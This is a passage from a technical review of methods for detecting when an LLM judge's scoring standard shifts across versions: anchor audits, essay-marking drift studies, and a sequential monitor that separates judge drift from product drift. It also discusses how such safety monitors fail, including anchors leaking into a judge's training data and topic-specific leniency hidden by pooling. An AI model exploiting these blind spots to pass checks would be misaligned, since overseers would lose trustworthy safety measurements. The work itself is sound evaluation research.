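Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge before it scores anything that matters. The judge scores a set of anchors from the same field as the real work. Theirs had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The user then makes three checks in order:

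1. If more than half the new scores fall on one value, or the sound and flawed anchors score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold the new version.
2. If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's do with its own rerun, rescore the old work or keep the old version.
3. If more than 10% of the anchors change sides of the pass mark, recalibrate.

The first check would catch a failure like Mistral's, mainly through the share of identical scores. The gap between sound and flawed anchors is less reliable. It was 0.24 for the new Mistral, so close to the limit that this measure would have caught the failure in only about half of the resampled anchor sets.

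The second check is too sensitive to help much in choosing a remedy. Qwen's rankings fail it, and so do those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which Zhang and Yang tested later. Yet Zhang and Yang treat both changes as moved origins and recommend recalibrating. Almost any replacement will reorder some items, so a developer needs to decide in advance how much reordering it can accept.

Zhang and Yang chose their limits after seeing data from the first three families, so the later tests are fairer. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of proposals switched between pass and fail. On 220 other proposals, it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter and 33% switched. The audit had correctly recommended recalibration but badly underestimated the size of the change. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced the share that switched from 33% to 19%. In the other test,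 a larger DeepSeek model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than a smaller one, and the audit again recommended recalibration. Nobody checked that result on other proposals.

In this study, about 24 anchors were enough to show that a judge was working properly, provided they included both sound and flawed work. A result close to one of the limits needs a check with more anchors.

A developer would have to change the first check for harm labels. A good judge should label most of a safe model's answers harmless, so it is normal for more than half of its labels to be the same. It would be better to test the new judge on anchors that are half harmful and half harmless. If its sensitivity plus specificity on them is close to 1, it is doing little better than guessing.

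### Essay marks before and after an update

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured version changes with far more scores, and its hypotheses were fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays.

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points higher than the human markers' and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points lower, so the two judges differed by 219 points. The correlations between the judges' marks and the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so it was almost impossible to tell from them how strict each judge was. On the English essays, the judges' average marks varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of two trained human markers.

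All five version changes shifted the average mark by more than chance would explain:

| Old version | New version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a user can't predict the next change from the last one. Unlike Zhang and Yang, Sunkavalli used models hosted by Amazon, so some of the changes may come from the software that runs the models rather than from the models themselves. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable before it could mark the English essays.

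The judges' agreement with human markers clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change the judges' strictness and leave agreement about the same. A developer that tracks only agreement might therefore notice an update, but wouldn't learn whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

Comparing the two versions' average marks is a more efficient check. If both versions marked the same 20 essays, this comparison would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus would take about 100 essays.

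Harm labels would need more anchors, because a yes-or-no label contains less information than a mark out of 1,000. Suppose a new judge changes 4% of labels from harmless to harmful and 1% from harmful to harmless. A developer would need about 430 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the developer used only borderline answers, and the judge changed 20% of those labels to harmful and 5% to harmless, about 85 would be enough. But borderline answers would exaggerate the change in the overall rate of harmful labels, so the developer would still need a random sample to measure it.

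Recalibration works much better for averages than for individual decisions. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct each judge's average reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still disagreed with the human marks. The marks came from essay-correction websites that published no information about the markers, and some of the disagreement may be the markers' error.

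The correction worked much better when Sunkavalli simulated the average score of a group of students whose essays hadn't changed. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 made the group appear to get 133 points worse. Recalibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulations. A harmful-response rate is also an average, so recalibration might correct the rate even if many individual labels remain wrong.

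### Finding out which one changed

A developer that knows when its judge will change can run an audit beforehand. But a provider may change a hosted judge without telling anyone. If the judge's scores for a product then fall, the developer can't tell whether the product or the judge caused the drop.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to separate the two. The main monitor has an inexpensive judge score every answer and a stronger judge score a sample, then combines them with a form of prediction-powered inference. It raises an alarm when the product's scores seem to have fallen. A second monitor checks the stronger judge against anchors:

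1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside 200 items with human labels and never changes either the items or the labels. It records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.
2. After every fifth answer from the product, the current judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
3. The monitor compares the new gap with the original average and updates a running total of evidence that the judge has changed.
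4. When the total reaches a fixed limit, the monitor raises an alarm about the judge.

A change in the product can't affect the second monitor, because the anchors don't come from the product's new answers. Only a change in the judge, its instructions, or the software it runs on can shift the gap.

The running total works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts at 1, and each rescored anchor changes it as follows:

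new total = old total × (1 + stake × (original gap − latest gap))

Li scales the gap to lie between 0 and 1. If the original gap is 0.50, every new gap is 0.40 and the stake is 1, the total grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 answers from the product. Real gaps vary, so detection usually takes longer. A second total, with the signs reversed, tests for a more lenient judge.

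If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average. The probability that a total will ever reach 100 is then at most 1%, however often someone checks it. Five scored qualities and two directions make ten totals, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 10%.

When an alarm sounds, a simple rule is used to attribute the change to the judge or the product. If the judge alarm sounds first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, the change is attributed to the judge. Otherwise, it is attributed to the product. Waiting for 300 answers gives the judge alarm time to sound.

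Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300, and then repeated the tests on text summaries:

| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Blamed the judge after a change to stricter instructions, with a wait of 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False judge alarms with no change | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

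The 60 runs in the first test all cover the same version change. They use the same two judges' scores for the same pool of 1,498 items, drawn in different random orders. Moving from a Pro model to a Flash model is also a larger change than many updates. Li found no run in which the method attributed this switch to a change in the product, but that mistake was very unlikely because Flash gave higher scores and the product alarm responds only to falling ones.

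The stricter instructions are a better test, because they did lower the product's scores. But in half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and Li counted only "judge" as the correct verdict. Seven of the ten errors on chatbot answers came from that half, where blaming the product was partly right. The rule is deliberately cautious about trusting a product alarm when the judge has changed. In a safety test, a developer might therefore dismiss a real rise in harmful answers as a problem with the judge. After a "judge" verdict, people should label some of the product's recent answers before anyone decides the product is fine.

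Using too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. With 50 anchors, rescored only after every twentieth answer, the method detected 4 of the 60 switches to Flash. In another test, Li artificially made the judge much stricter. With 50 anchors and a shorter wait of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and more frequent rescoring, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60.

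Li compared the method with what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test repeated after every new anchor score. On chatbot answers, the z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Each test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, so repeating it makes at least one much more likely. If the tests were independent, 27 of them would be enough to bring that chance to 75%. Li's tests overlap, so they aren't independent, but each stream had about 240 anchor scores, which is easily enough tests to cause the problem.

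Li's method can be slow even when it is correct, taking a median of 498 answers to detect the switch to Flash. A developer that controls when the switch happens should have both versions score all the anchors at once instead of waiting for evidence to build up.

Li's monitor also pools all topics. If a new judge became more lenient only about chemical weapons, and those were 5% of the anchors, most of the change would be hidden in the pooled result. A developer could keep a separate set of anchors for each of the most serious topics, but would need many more human labels.

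### When anchors get old or leak

The main tests of these methods used research proposals, student essays, summaries, and chatbot answers rated for quality. None involved deciding whether an AI's answer was harmful. The methods should work the same way on harm labels, but nobody knows whether a new version of the judge typically shifts those labels more or less than it shifts the ratings in these tests.

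Harm also changes faster than most of this material. An anchor set from last year covers only last year's models and attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy can depend heavily on the model and attack, so a judge could label every old anchor exactly as before and still fail on a new attack, such as one that hides instructions in a strange format.

Developers can add recent answers to the anchor set each time they test a model. If they replace all the anchors at once, they can't tell whether the judge or the anchors' difficulty has changed. Keeping some old anchors lets them compare the judge's standard over time, while the new ones show whether it can handle current answers.

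Anchors can also leak into training data. If a judge has learned the anchors' correct labels, it will do well on them whatever standard it applies to other items, and the check will miss the change it was meant to find. When Zhang and Yang asked their judges to identify the papers behind the proposals, the new Qwen got 29% right and the old one 12%. This suggests that public anchors may become less trustworthy with each version, though it doesn't prove that the new version had trained on the papers, since a model can sometimes work out a title from the content.

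Sunkavalli tested for leaks by giving judges the first 150 words of public essays and asking them to continue the text. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorization. This test can detect when a model has memorized an essay almost word for word, but it would miss a model that has memorized only the essay's mark.

Keeping the anchors private helps, but a hosted judge has to receive their text every time it scores them. The developer doesn't have to send the human labels, and should store them separately. The developer can also have people label some newly written answers of the same kind. If the judge agrees with the human labels much more closely on the old anchors than on the new answers, it may have seen the anchors before, or the new answers may be harder.

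The human labels may be out of date even if nobody has leaked them. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that people's views of toxic language change, so some of Perspective's new scores may have been better than its old ones. Practical dangers change too. An answer that describes a minor software flaw might deserve a "harmless" label until AI agents can exploit such flaws with little effort. A new judge that labels it harmful would then look wrong on the anchors, and recalibrating the judge to match the old labels would restore the outdated standard.

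Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically for this reason. People could relabel a random sample each year without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones much more than the new graders differ from each other, the human standard has probably changed. The developer then has to update the labels and measure the judge against them again. It should also rescore its older models' saved answers, because rates based on the old standard can't be compared with new ones.
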